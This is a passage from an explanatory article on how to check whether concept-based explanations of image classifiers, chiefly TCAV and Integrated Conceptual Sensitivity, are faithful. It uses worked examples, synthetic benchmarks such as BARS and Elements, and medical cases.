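# Testing concept-based explanations against known answers when expert labels are scarce

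## What does a concept-based explanation claim, and what would make it true?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "zebra" and "horse", or close-up pictures of moles into "melanoma" and "benign". Many image classifiers are neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The last layer gives a score for every class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights, often millions of them, until the scores fit the labels on a large set of examples. No programmer specifies what counts as a zebra, and a zoologist or dermatologist would recognise hardly any of the steps in the resulting calculation.

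Many attempts to explain such a network start from the pixels. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels of one picture to which the class score is most sensitive. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, object that such a map shows where in the picture something mattered but not what it was. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could stand for the stripes, the colour or the outline. Concept-based explanations start instead from properties of an input that people can name and recognise, such as "striped", or a pigment network (a mesh of brown lines) in a skin lesion. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides these methods into those that look for concepts in single neurons and those that look for them in a whole layer. The best-known layer method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg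 and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

A concept-based explanation makes a claim about the network, not about the objects it classifies. With thirty pictures per concept from an image search engine, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "arms" mattered more to a network's class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Arms are not part of a dumbbell, but it is plausible that they matter to the network, since earlier researchers had generated a picture of what one of its neurons responded to and got a dumbbell with an arm holding it.

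### From examples to a score

TCAV analyzes a trained classifier one layer at a time, without changing it. The analyst first collects a probe set of positive examples that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, which are usually random pictures. Neither has to come from the classifier's training data. A small number of positives can be enough, and *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial from Google's PAIR research group, gives at least 15 as a rule of thumb.

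The analyst then runs every example through the network up to the chosen layer and treats its activations there as the coordinates of a point. Next, the analyst fits a linear classifier to these points to find the flat boundary that best separates the positives from the negatives. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the positive side. Scaling it to length one is convenient.

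So far the class "zebra" has played no part. It comes in with the question of what happens to the zebra score when the activations of a zebra picture move a little way along the CAV. Write f(x) for the activations of input x at the layer, h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for the class, and v for the CAV. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept at x is the directional derivative

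S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the class score rises with each activation, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the result is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a layer has only two activations and the class has five inputs. Let the CAV be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one.

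| Input | Gradient of the class score | Product with the CAV | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 | yes |
| 4 | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16 | yes |
| 5 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44 | no |

Four of the five products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Input 1 has a product of 1.0 and input 3 has a product of 0.1, so the class score rises ten times as fast along the CAV for input 1, but both inputs count equally. If all four positive products shrank to 0.01, the TCAV score would still be 0.8, but the average derivative would be −0.08 and the concept would on balance lower the class score. A TCAV score therefore measures how widespread an effect is within a class, not how large it is. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead.

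Counting signs also means that a small change in the CAV can change the score sharply. Turning the CAV in the example by about twelve degrees, to (0.75, 0.66), changes the product for input 3 to −0.045, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6. A new batch of random negatives can easily turn a CAV that far when the probe set is small. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces the count with a smooth curve of adjustable steepness, so that an input with a product near zero counts for about half and one with a large positive product counts for nearly one.

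Published TCAV scores may not be comparable, because the paper's formula and the official code can give different results. The formula differentiates the class output. According to the PyTorch Concepts documentation for *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the official code instead differentiates the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the class's probability. That probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose there are only two classes, and for every zebra picture a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score at a rate of 1 and the tiger score at a rate of 2. Every zebra picture counts as positive under the formula because the zebra score rises, but as negative under the code because "zebra" becomes less probable. The same network would therefore get a TCAV score of 1 from the formula and 0 from the code.

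The choice of layer also matters. Nicolson and colleagues show that if only a linear step follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so a single CAV can score only exactly 0 or 1, and they exclude such layers. Earlier layers can also give contradictory results. In one of their networks, the shape "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although a linear classifier could recognise crosses at both with more than 93% accuracy. A TCAV result applies to a particular combination of concept, class and layer, but summaries tend to omit the layer, which makes the claim broader than what was measured.

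### The test over repeated runs

Two sets of random pictures also yield a CAV, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of points. The resulting direction may be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random examples each time. They then run a two-sided t-test of the null hypothesis that the mean TCAV score is 0.5, halving the significance threshold because they count two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction). If the test rejects the null hypothesis, they treat the concept as related to the class.

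The team's released code instead tests whether the concept's scores have the same mean as the scores of random CAVs, for which both halves of the probe set are random pictures. Nicolson and colleagues run the same test with 30 CAVs per concept and present it as the original paper's test, although that paper's text mentions only a comparison with 0.5.

The two versions usually agree. Swapping the two halves of a random probe set reverses the CAV and turns a score of, say, 0.7 into 0.3, so scores over many random pairs should average about 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues find a random mean very close to 0.5, and PAIR expects that value for a well-calibrated classifier. Comparing against random CAVs is still better practice, because it measures the reference point instead of assuming it and accounts for how widely random scores scatter.

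*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) illustrates current practice. It covers three network designs at two layers each. For every concept, it trains 20 CAVs and reserves a quarter of the examples for each CAV to measure how accurately the CAV separates them. It compares the 20 concept scores with 20 scores from random sets using a Welch t-test, which does not assume equal variance in the two groups. Because it tests seven concepts, it applies a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It reports the effect size as the mean concept score minus the mean random score.

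Passing such a test establishes less than the word "significant" suggests, for two reasons. First, the result depends on the number of runs. If a concept's scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, testing them against a fixed 0.5 gives a t-value of about 4.5 with 500 runs, far beyond any usual threshold, but about 0.9 with 20 runs, which is not significant. The classifier and the concept are the same in both cases. Second, the result depends on what varies between runs. Nicolson and colleagues change only the negative examples, so a peculiarity of the positives (all the striped objects happen to be shirts, say) recurs in every run and looks like stability. The melanoma audit redraws both the positives and the negatives, which is more demanding, but a peculiarity of the whole pool would still recur.

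PAIR's tutorial gives a small example that uses text instead of images. The analyst picks the 28 sentences that contain "acting", "actor" or "actress" from a set of film-review sentences, and the resulting concept scores about 0.91 for the class "positive review". The concept "music" does not differ significantly from random sets. This result is harder to interpret, because either a poor probe set or a classifier that ignores music can produce it.

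### Encoded, used, and mixed with other concepts

Nicolson and colleagues list three questions that a test of concept-based explanations must help answer: whether the network represents the concept, whether it uses the concept to make its prediction, and how it represents concepts that are correlated. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

A layer encodes a concept if the concept can be read from the layer's activations. The evidence is a linear classifier's accuracy on examples it has not seen. For this purpose, the classifier behind a CAV is the same as what language researchers call a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on how networks work internally, warns that a layer can hold information that no later step uses, some of it left over from earlier processing. For example, suppose a layer has two activations.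 The first is 1 when the input is striped and 0 otherwise, and the class score is three times the second. A probe will detect stripes with perfect accuracy even though the class score does not depend on the stripe activation.

This also happens in trained networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes extracted a property of the input from the network's representation with high accuracy, even though the task did not require that property. A probe can also mislead by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose work is reviewed in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. These labels have no linguistic content, so any accuracy on them comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. They subtract that accuracy from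 the accuracy on the real property and call the difference selectivity. A selective probe is better evidence that the network encodes the property, but it is no evidence that the network uses it.

A classifier uses a concept if changing the concept, with the rest held fixed, changes the classifier's output. TCAV comes closer to testing this than a probe does, because the gradient runs through all the layers that follow. In the two-activation example, the CAV for stripes is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 3), so their product is zero and TCAV correctly finds no positive influence. But TCAV moves the activations by an infinitesimal amount in a direction picked out by a linear classifier, rather than adding stripes to a picture or removing them. To conclude that the classifier uses stripes, one has to assume that this direction represents stripes and nothing else, and that the effect of a tiny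 step predicts the effect of the whole concept. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* cites a standard under which a good intervention changes only the factor it is meant to change, leaves everything else as intact as possible, and has its outcome judged against a prediction made in advance. The step along a CAV has a predicted direction, but we don't know whether it changes only one factor.

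This assumption tends to fail when concepts are correlated. In the two-activation example, suppose the striped examples in the probe set also happen to have high values of the second activation. The linear classifier will then put weight on both activations, and the CAV might be (0.8, 0.6). Its dot product with the gradient (0, 3) is 1.8 for every input, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1, even though the network by construction does not use stripes. PAIR describes the same problem with reviews. If every review that mentions music happened to be glowing, the "music" concept would also be a "glowing review" concept, and its high score would not be due to music. The tutorial's remedy, which works only for correlations that someone has noticed, is to add negative examples that share the unwanted property, such as plain T-shirts when all the striped examples are T-shirts.

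The correlation can also be in the network's own training data, where no choice of probe set can remove it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, built to have a known answer, in which only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not mention colour. They call the score misleading because the network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly and so probably did not use red. I would not rely heavily on that argument, because when only triangles are red, a network that identified red triangles by colour and other shapes by outline would also make no mistakes. Testing the network on a red striped square, which the training data never contained, would distinguish the two possibilities.

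The same experiments showed a subtler kind of mixing. Each shape had a single colour, and the CAVs for different colours pointed partly away from each other, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". If a class depended on the absence of blue, a step towards red could raise its score. An analyst who had tested only "red" would then name red instead of blue as the colour that mattered.

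### A concept missing from the picture and a concept missing from the reasons

That last case is possible because a classifier can treat the absence of a concept as evidence. A doctor who rules out a disease because a typical sign is missing has relied on that sign. *What is Missing?* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small network and tiny images. Images in one class contain a green pixel and images in the other do not. The number of other coloured pixels varies between 8 and 12 in both classes, so only green tells them apart. The network learnt to encode the absence of green, but common explanation methods had trouble showing this. One method, which searches for the most telling difference between two images, singled out the green pixel but did not indicate whether its presence or its absence mattered. One of the remedies that worked was to search for the input that minimises a unit's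 activation.

"The concept is absent" can thus mean either that a picture shows no green, which may be the classifier's whole reason for its answer, or that the classifier doesn't use green at all, so adding or removing it would change nothing. TCAV scores distinguish these cases in principle. If a step towards green lowers the class score for nearly all inputs, the TCAV score is near 0, and the class depends on green about as consistently as a class with a score near 1. A concept the classifier doesn't use should score about the same as random CAVs, usually around 0.5. A score of 0.05 is therefore a sign of reliance on the concept's absence, though readers who take the scale to run from "unimportant" to "important" will mistake it for irrelevance.

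### Correct labels are not knowledge of the classifier

A concept-based explanation is true if the classifier's output changes with the concept in the way the explanation states. Independent knowledge of how the output changes is ground truth about the classifier, and an explanation that agrees with what the classifier computes is faithful. Datasets come with a different kind of ground truth, which is correct labels on the inputs. Eye doctors can mark every small haemorrhage in ten thousand photographs without learning anything about a network that grades those photographs. Knowing the rule that defines the classes is not enough either. Nicolson and colleagues wrote the rule for their own synthetic pictures, but they point out that it relates concept to class in the dataset, while a test of faithfulness requires knowing how the concept influences the network's predictions.

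In medical applications, it is easy to confuse the signs a model uses with the signs it should use, because the expert who supplies the labels also has firm views about which signs ought to count. Kim and colleagues faced this problem with a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The classifier graded photographs of the back of the eye from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (proliferative disease). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors associate with that level and a low score to one that they do not.

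The result for level 1, the mild form, was different. A type of lesion that the paper abbreviates as HMA had a relatively high TCAV score, although doctors take it as a sign of a more advanced level. By the doctors' rule this was a mistake, but the classifier was known to often grade level 1 cases as level 2. Rather than reject the explanation, the expert whom the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

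The episode suggests that TCAV had found something real, since HMA and the grading error both involve a confusion of level 1 with level 2, but the evidence is weaker than it may look. A high score for HMA at level 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the level 1 score, which on its own would pull a case towards level 1, not up to level 2. To produce the error, the same step would have to raise the level 2 score by more, and the paper does not report that comparison. Nobody removed the lesions from the pictures to see whether the wrong grades went away. The team had independent evidence about how the classifier behaved, which is more than most medical studies of this kind have, but it did not know which signs the classifier used.

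Even so, the example is enough to rule out the popular practice of judging explanations by whether they agree with an expert. If the team had scored TCAV by its agreement with the doctor, it would have counted the level 1 result as a failure of TCAV, when the classifier may well have been at fault. The agreement at level 4 doesn't prove that TCAV succeeded, either. A faithful explanation of a good classifier would agree with the doctor, but a program that copied the signs for each level from a textbook, without examining the classifier at all, would agree just as well.

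## How can a classifier be built whose use of concepts is known?

The eye-disease result remained uncertain because nobody knew which signs the classifier used. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by training a new classifier on data they control. If every class contains as many red objects as green ones, colour doesn't help to predict the class, so training doesn't reward outputs that depend on it. If a caption names the class in every picture, the network may learn to read the caption, recognise the object or do both. In both cases, the design of the data only makes the network more likely to use some concepts than others, so the tester must also check how the trained network behaves to have ground truth about it.

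### Captions and tags on photographs

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV this way in the paper that introduced it. They printed a word at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of these pictures that differed in how often the word was wrong. At a noise level of 0, every cab is labelled "cab". At 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaces the right one in 30% of the pictures. At 1, every picture has a random word, so the caption gives no information about the class.

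They tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the image, and if accuracy dropped, they concluded that it had needed the caption. They called this an approximate ground truth. They then trained one CAV for the image, using pictures of the class, and one for the caption, using pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

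For cabs, all four networks seemed to rely mainly on the image, judging by their accuracy without captions, and TCAV gave the image concept a high score in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept both rose with the noise level. This agreement is encouraging, but it is based on four networks and a comparison of the shapes of two graphs.

The team used the same networks to test whether people could tell from saliency maps if the image or the caption mattered more to a network. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each looked at maps for one network, trained with either perfect or random captions. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. Workers rated the correct one as more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about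 as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This comparison favors TCAV, because untrained workers interpreted the maps while the researchers interpreted the TCAV scores themselves. The 52% result is good evidence that these maps mislead people, but we don't know how well the same people would have done with TCAV.

The caption-free test would also miss a network that recognises cabs without captions but follows the caption when there is one. To find out which signal a network follows, the tester has to make the caption and the image disagree. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Visual-TCAV* with the same three classes, using tags instead of captions. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square of random size and position: a purple Z for zebras, a magenta T for taxis and a cyan C for cucumbers. They trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%,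 50%, 75% and 100% of the training pictures, and tested each on 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class. A network that still classifies a taxi with a Z tag as a taxi gives the taxi more weight than the tag.

The first four networks classified 96.5%, 96.2%, 96.2% and 95.2% of untagged pictures correctly, so they hardly differ by the standard of the caption experiment. They differ greatly on wrongly tagged pictures, where accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks took for taxis because of the T. The fifth network, trained only on tagged pictures, got 36.2% of the untagged pictures right, little better than guessing among three classes.

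TCAV was right about the networks at the two extremes. It showed sensitivity to the objects and none to the tags in the network trained without tags, and sensitivity to the T and the C in the network trained only on tagged pictures. It missed most of the change between those extremes. The objects had very similar TCAV scores in the first four networks, and the C had almost the same score in the networks trained with 25%, 75% and 100% tags. De Santis and colleagues count this against TCAV, and by the wrong-tag test they are right. By the no-tag test, though, similar scores for the objects in the first four networks would have been correct. The wrong-tag test seems to me the better standard only because it changes a concept while the object stays in place, but that is what matters here, since it is what "used" means.

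The Z shows that training data alone can't establish which concepts a network uses. In the fifth network's training pictures, the Z predicted "zebra" perfectly, but the network didn't use it. It classified any picture without a T or a C as a zebra, with or without a Z. A tester who looked only at the training data would have listed the Z as used and marked TCAV wrong for finding no sensitivity to it.

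De Santis and colleagues propose a measure that adds up how much a concept's activations contribute to the class score in the part of the picture where the concept appears. It matched the wrong-tag results more closely than TCAV did, and assigned the Z almost no importance. But it can't represent the network's actual rule for zebras, because that rule depends on two tags being absent, and the measure discards negative contributions when there are more than two classes.

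### A bar whose colour doesn't matter

With the tags, TCAV missed differences in importance because it counted only signs. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same counting can make an unused concept look important. The experiment used BARS, a set of noisy 100 by 100 pixel images from earlier research on the causal effects of concepts. Each image shows a red or green bar that is either horizontal or vertical, and colour and orientation are independent of each other. One small three-layer network learnt to predict the orientation and another the colour.

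The orientation network classified every test image correctly. To confirm that it ignored colour, Schrouff and colleagues compared its output for red and green versions of the same image. The predicted probability changed by an average of 0.0011 over the test set, about a tenth of a percentage point. This comparison is stronger evidence than accuracy alone because it would detect an effect of colour too small to change the predicted class.

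The orientation network still encoded colour, which linear classifiers could predict from all three layers with a perfect score on held-out images. In the colour network, linear classifiers could hardly predict orientation, scoring between 51 and 59 on a scale where 50 is guessing. A likely reason is that colour is easy to extract from the raw pixels and survives the early layers unless something removes it, while orientation has to be computed. Colour in the orientation network is the more useful case for testing explanations, because a method that confuses "encoded" with "used" will fail on it.

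TCAV failed on it. The colour concept had a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers, even after a correction for the number of layers and concepts tested. Its derivatives were smaller than those for orientation, but the score does not depend on their size.

The two-activation network from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its class score is three times the second activation, and stripes affect only the first. If a small error in the probe set tilts the CAV for stripes from (1, 0) to about (1, 0.01), its product with the gradient (0, 3) is 0.03 for every input, and the TCAV score is 1. An equal tilt the other way gives a product of −0.03 and a score of 0. Schrouff and colleagues saw this pattern in their networks. Scores for irrelevant concepts clustered at 0 and 1, and resampling the probe set flipped them between the two. Such scores average 0.5 only if tilts in both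 directions are equally common. If one direction is even slightly more common, the result will be significant given enough runs.

### Measuring the size of the effect

Schrouff and colleagues' remedy is Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which measures how much of the class probability a concept accounts for, compared with a baseline input. It borrows from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. With f(x) and v as before, let h now give the class probability, and let a′ be the activations of the baseline, which might be a black picture. Then

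ICS(x) = [(f(x) − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(f(x) − a′)) · v dt

The first factor is the distance between the input and the baseline in the direction of the concept. The second is the average slope of the class probability in that direction, taken along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Averaging ICS over many inputs gives a score for the whole class.

The formula becomes simpler if the baseline is the input itself with some amount λ of the concept direction subtracted, so that a′ = f(x) − λv. The path then runs exactly along the CAV, and the integral reduces to a difference:

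ICS(x) = h(f(x)) − h(f(x) − λv)

This is the drop in probability when one removes λ units of the concept from the activations. If we use the class score instead of the probability in the two-activation network, removing two units along the tilted CAV (1, 0.01) lowers the score by 0.06. Removing two along (0, 1), which the network does use, lowers it by 6. Both directions would have a TCAV score of 1.

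To compare the two measures, the team used the Model Contrast Score (MCS), which Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim had defined in 2019. It needs two networks, one with the concept as a target and one for which the concept is irrelevant:

MCS = (score of the concept for its own class in the first network) − (highest score of the concept for any class in the second network)

Only correctly classified inputs count, which keeps the networks' mistakes out of the comparison. With TCAV scores the ideal result is 0.5, because a used concept should score 1 and an unused one 0.5. With ICS an unused concept should score 0, so the MCS should be positive, and the larger the better. These are the median results on BARS, with 95% intervals from resampling:

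| Concept | Layer | MCS with TCAV (ideal 0.5) | MCS with ICS, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | first | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Orientation | second | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) |
| Orientation | third | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) |
| Colour | first | 0.93 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| Colour | second | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) |
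| Colour | third | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |

The TCAV interval spans 0 to 1 in five of the six rows, so a single run gives almost no information about whether the network uses the concept. Every ICS interval is well above zero.

BAM, also by Yang and Kim, is a harder test with real photographs. Its 90,000 balanced training images show objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, pasted onto scenes of ten kinds, such as bedrooms and bowling alleys. One network learns to name the object and another the scene. When Yang and Kim removed the relevant part of the picture, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the object network can't identify the object from the background alone. The background might still affect its output when the object is present, which makes the ground truth less certain than in BARS. Nicolson and colleagues likewise object that real images make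 it hard to establish how concepts and predictions are related.

Schrouff and colleagues tested three objects and three scenes on a ResNet50, a widely used image network with many layers. The table gives the range of the six median scores, with ICS computed by subtracting a fixed amount of the concept direction (λ = 100).

| Part of the network | MCS with TCAV (ideal 0.5) | MCS with ICS |
|---|---|---|
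| Third block | 0.04 to 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.25 |
| Fourth block | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.53 |
| Fifth block | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.92 |

ICS is clearly better near the output. In the third block it separates used from unused concepts poorly, and for five of the six concepts the interval includes zero. TCAV's medians are closest to the ideal in the fourth block, but the intervals are wide. How well each method works therefore depends on the block.

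The MCS may also be biased against TCAV here. It subtracts the highest of ten class scores in the network for which the concept is irrelevant. If those scores fall near 0 or 1 by chance, at least one of the ten will usually be near 1, and the MCS will be near 0 even when the ten scores average 0.5. This affects ICS less, because the highest of ten values near zero is still near zero.

The size of an ICS score is also hard to interpret because it depends on the baseline. For "backpack" in the last layer, the MCS was 0.75 when the baseline was made by subtracting the concept direction, 0.18 with a black picture and 0.05 with a baseline chosen to leave the network undecided. With the subtraction method, a small λ makes every concept look unimportant, and a large enough λ makes every direction look relevant. The team left tuning λ to later work.

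The other result, which matters when labels are scarce, is that cutting the number of probe examples on BARS from 30 per activation to one per ten activations lowered the MCS from 45% to 15%. Even the lower ratio is higher than usual, since 60 examples for a layer of 2,048 activations is only about one per 34. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the examples improved the results on BAM for most layers, especially the deeper ones, but hardly helped with a black baseline. A low ICS score can therefore result from too few examples as well as from the network not using the concept.

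### Elements: accuracy as evidence of use

BARS has only two concepts, and the relations between BAM's concepts are hard to control. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements to control many concepts at once. In the standard version, each image contains four objects. Each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures (solid, spotted or striped), and varies in brightness, size, position and texture placement. A program draws an image in 0.004 seconds, about a thousand times faster than rendering a three-dimensional scene for CLEVR, an older synthetic dataset. A tester can therefore generate a new dataset for every question.

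Each class is a combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", which gives 153 classes. An image belongs to every class that one of its objects fits. A network can't recognise a striped triangle just by detecting stripes and a triangle in the same image, because they may belong to different objects. Nicolson and colleagues argue that, with a class for every combination, a network has to represent each concept and use it correctly to be accurate. Their six-layer network reached 99.98% accuracy on images kept out of training.

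The argument holds for the network's decisions. Striped triangles occur in every colour, so if the network recognises practically all of them, colour can rarely affect whether it classifies an image correctly as a striped triangle. But TCAV measures how the class score changes, and that score can change with colour while staying on the same side of the threshold. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the right TCAV score for colour is 0.5. Since a program draws the images, a tester could check whether colour affects the class score as in BARS, by redrawing the same object in another colour and comparing the scores.

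When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, TCAV did well. For "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. Changing the data or the probe set gave more interesting results.

The first of these concerns layers. A CAV for stripes at one layer may not have the same effect as a CAV for stripes at the next. If g turns the activations a of the earlier layer into those of the later one, the CAVs u and v are consistent when g(a + u) = g(a) + v for every input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires g to be a linear function plus, possibly, one that repeats with every step of u, which real networks are unlikely to satisfy. For example, a common operation replaces negative activations with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −0.5 raises it by only 0.5, so no single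 v fits both.

In practice, TCAV scores from different layers agree more often than this might suggest. The team rated agreement from 0, when a concept's scores are above the random score in half the layers and below it in the other half, to 1, when all are on the same side. The average rating on Elements was 0.84, but in 23% of cases the rating was 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers were on the opposite side from the rest. Knowing how the classes are defined helps identify which layer is wrong. The contradictory scores for "cross" in the previous section were for the class "solid red squares". A cross is not evidence for a solid red square, so the layer that gave it a positive influence was misleading.

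CAVs also mix concepts more when the concepts are more correlated in the training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three versions of the data: one with every combination, the one already described in which only triangles could be red, and one in which all triangles were red and nothing else was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept, probably because the network never had to tell red from triangular.

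Finally, a CAV can depend on position. If all the striped objects in a probe set are on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left". In a network whose layers keep the rough layout of the picture, an analyst can check for this by arranging the CAV's entries in the same layout and measuring their size at each position. Areas where the size is zero contribute nothing to the TCAV score.

The team used Elements to test whether such CAVs give correct answers, adding classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. A CAV's dependence on position can distort results when the probe set is chosen carelessly, but it can also show whether a network treats a concept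 differently in different places.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

An accurate network is guaranteed to use the intended concepts only if no other set of concepts gives the same labels. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of eight tasks in which a network can be accurate while using the wrong concepts. In one kind of task, the network has to classify whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will still get every label right. In a driving task, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights will still stop for both. The error shows only when the two call for different actions, for instance when an emergency vehicle may cross a red light.

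Bortolotti and colleagues call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. Their suite includes a program that counts the shortcuts a task's rules allow before anyone trains a network. For most tasks, the suite can also generate unfamiliar inputs that expose them. Counting shortcuts would be a useful check on any benchmark that infers concept use from accuracy. Elements looks fairly safe, since a model that swapped red and blue would mislabel many of its classes.

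For ordinary neural networks, which don't output concepts, rsbench uses TCAV to extract concept predictions and compares them with the true concepts. This tests whether the network encodes the concepts properly, but not whether a TCAV score correctly reflects which concepts the network uses, so success on rsbench can't replace a test like BARS.

### From made-up images to real ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a method may succeed on coloured bars and fail on moles. To know what a classifier uses, the testers make concepts independent, give them sharp outlines and label them without error. These conditions also give TCAV the best chance of being right. Medical images are more complicated, and the signs of disease in them tend to occur together and shade into one another. Experts may also disagree about them.

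One reply is that a method's failures on a simple benchmark are more likely than its successes to recur on harder tasks. If TCAV finds colour significant in a network that ignores it, even with only two concepts and perfect labels, then a significant score on skin lesions isn't enough to show that a classifier uses a concept. This supports using simple benchmarks to reject methods or find their weak points, but it gives little reason to trust a method that passes.

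Another reply is to make the test more realistic while still controlling part of it. The captions, the tags and BAM all add a known signal to real photographs, and researchers have done something similar with hospital tags in medical images. But the planted signal, such as a letter in a bright square, is usually much easier to recognise than the concepts doctors care about, such as an irregular pigment network.

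Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether the problems they found on Elements appear in networks trained on real images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, agreement between layers averaged 0.87 over 16 concepts and six classes, much the same as on Elements. They then trained a melanoma classifier and tested it with 12 expert-labelled concepts and three possible spurious signals that they labelled themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

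Linear classifiers recognised concepts much less accurately in real medical images than in the made-up images of Elements. The tests on Elements used only layers where accuracy was at least 90%. For the medical concepts, accuracy was only 50% to 65% with random pictures as negatives, and 60% to 75% with pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept. With the expert-marked negatives, however, CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often became more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other concept, probably because they shared negatives.

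This problem wasn't visible in the TCAV scores themselves. Many agreed across layers, and the irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. The checks developed on synthetic images were therefore useful on real ones, mainly because they showed that the results were too unreliable to interpret.

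Another approach is to test whether explanations help people predict what a network will do with real pictures. Schrouff and colleagues gave 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners 40 pictures and asked whether a network would call each one a zebra. Without explanations they were right 69% of the time. Those who saw scores for the class as a whole did no better, at 65%, while those who also saw ICS scores for each picture reached 82%. The improvement was small and not statistically significant for the pictures that the network got wrong, of which there were only 11. Explanations would be most valuable for these pictures, because people can't predict the network's answer by assuming that it matches their own.

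None of this settles a disagreement between TCAV and ICS on a real classifier. For the class "basketball" in a network trained on ImageNet, Schrouff and colleagues found TCAV scores of 0.85 for the players' perceived gender and 0.91 for their perceived race, while the ICS scores were no different from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Results on BARS suggest that the high TCAV scores may be false alarms, but results on BAM suggest that ICS can be close to zero for a concept the network uses, especially when examples are few. The team notes that its result doesn't prove the network unbiased. Deciding between the two methods would require pictures in which only the players change.

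## Can edited inputs show what a classifier relies on?

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in one concept and ideally in nothing else, such as two pictures of the same basketball game that differ only in the players' perceived race. A tester can run both pictures through the classifier and subtract one output from the other to measure how much the classifier uses that concept for that picture. The tester doesn't have to train the classifier or look inside it, so this also works on classifiers already in use, when it is too late to plant a signal in the training data. The measurement is valid only if the edit changes nothing but the intended concept.

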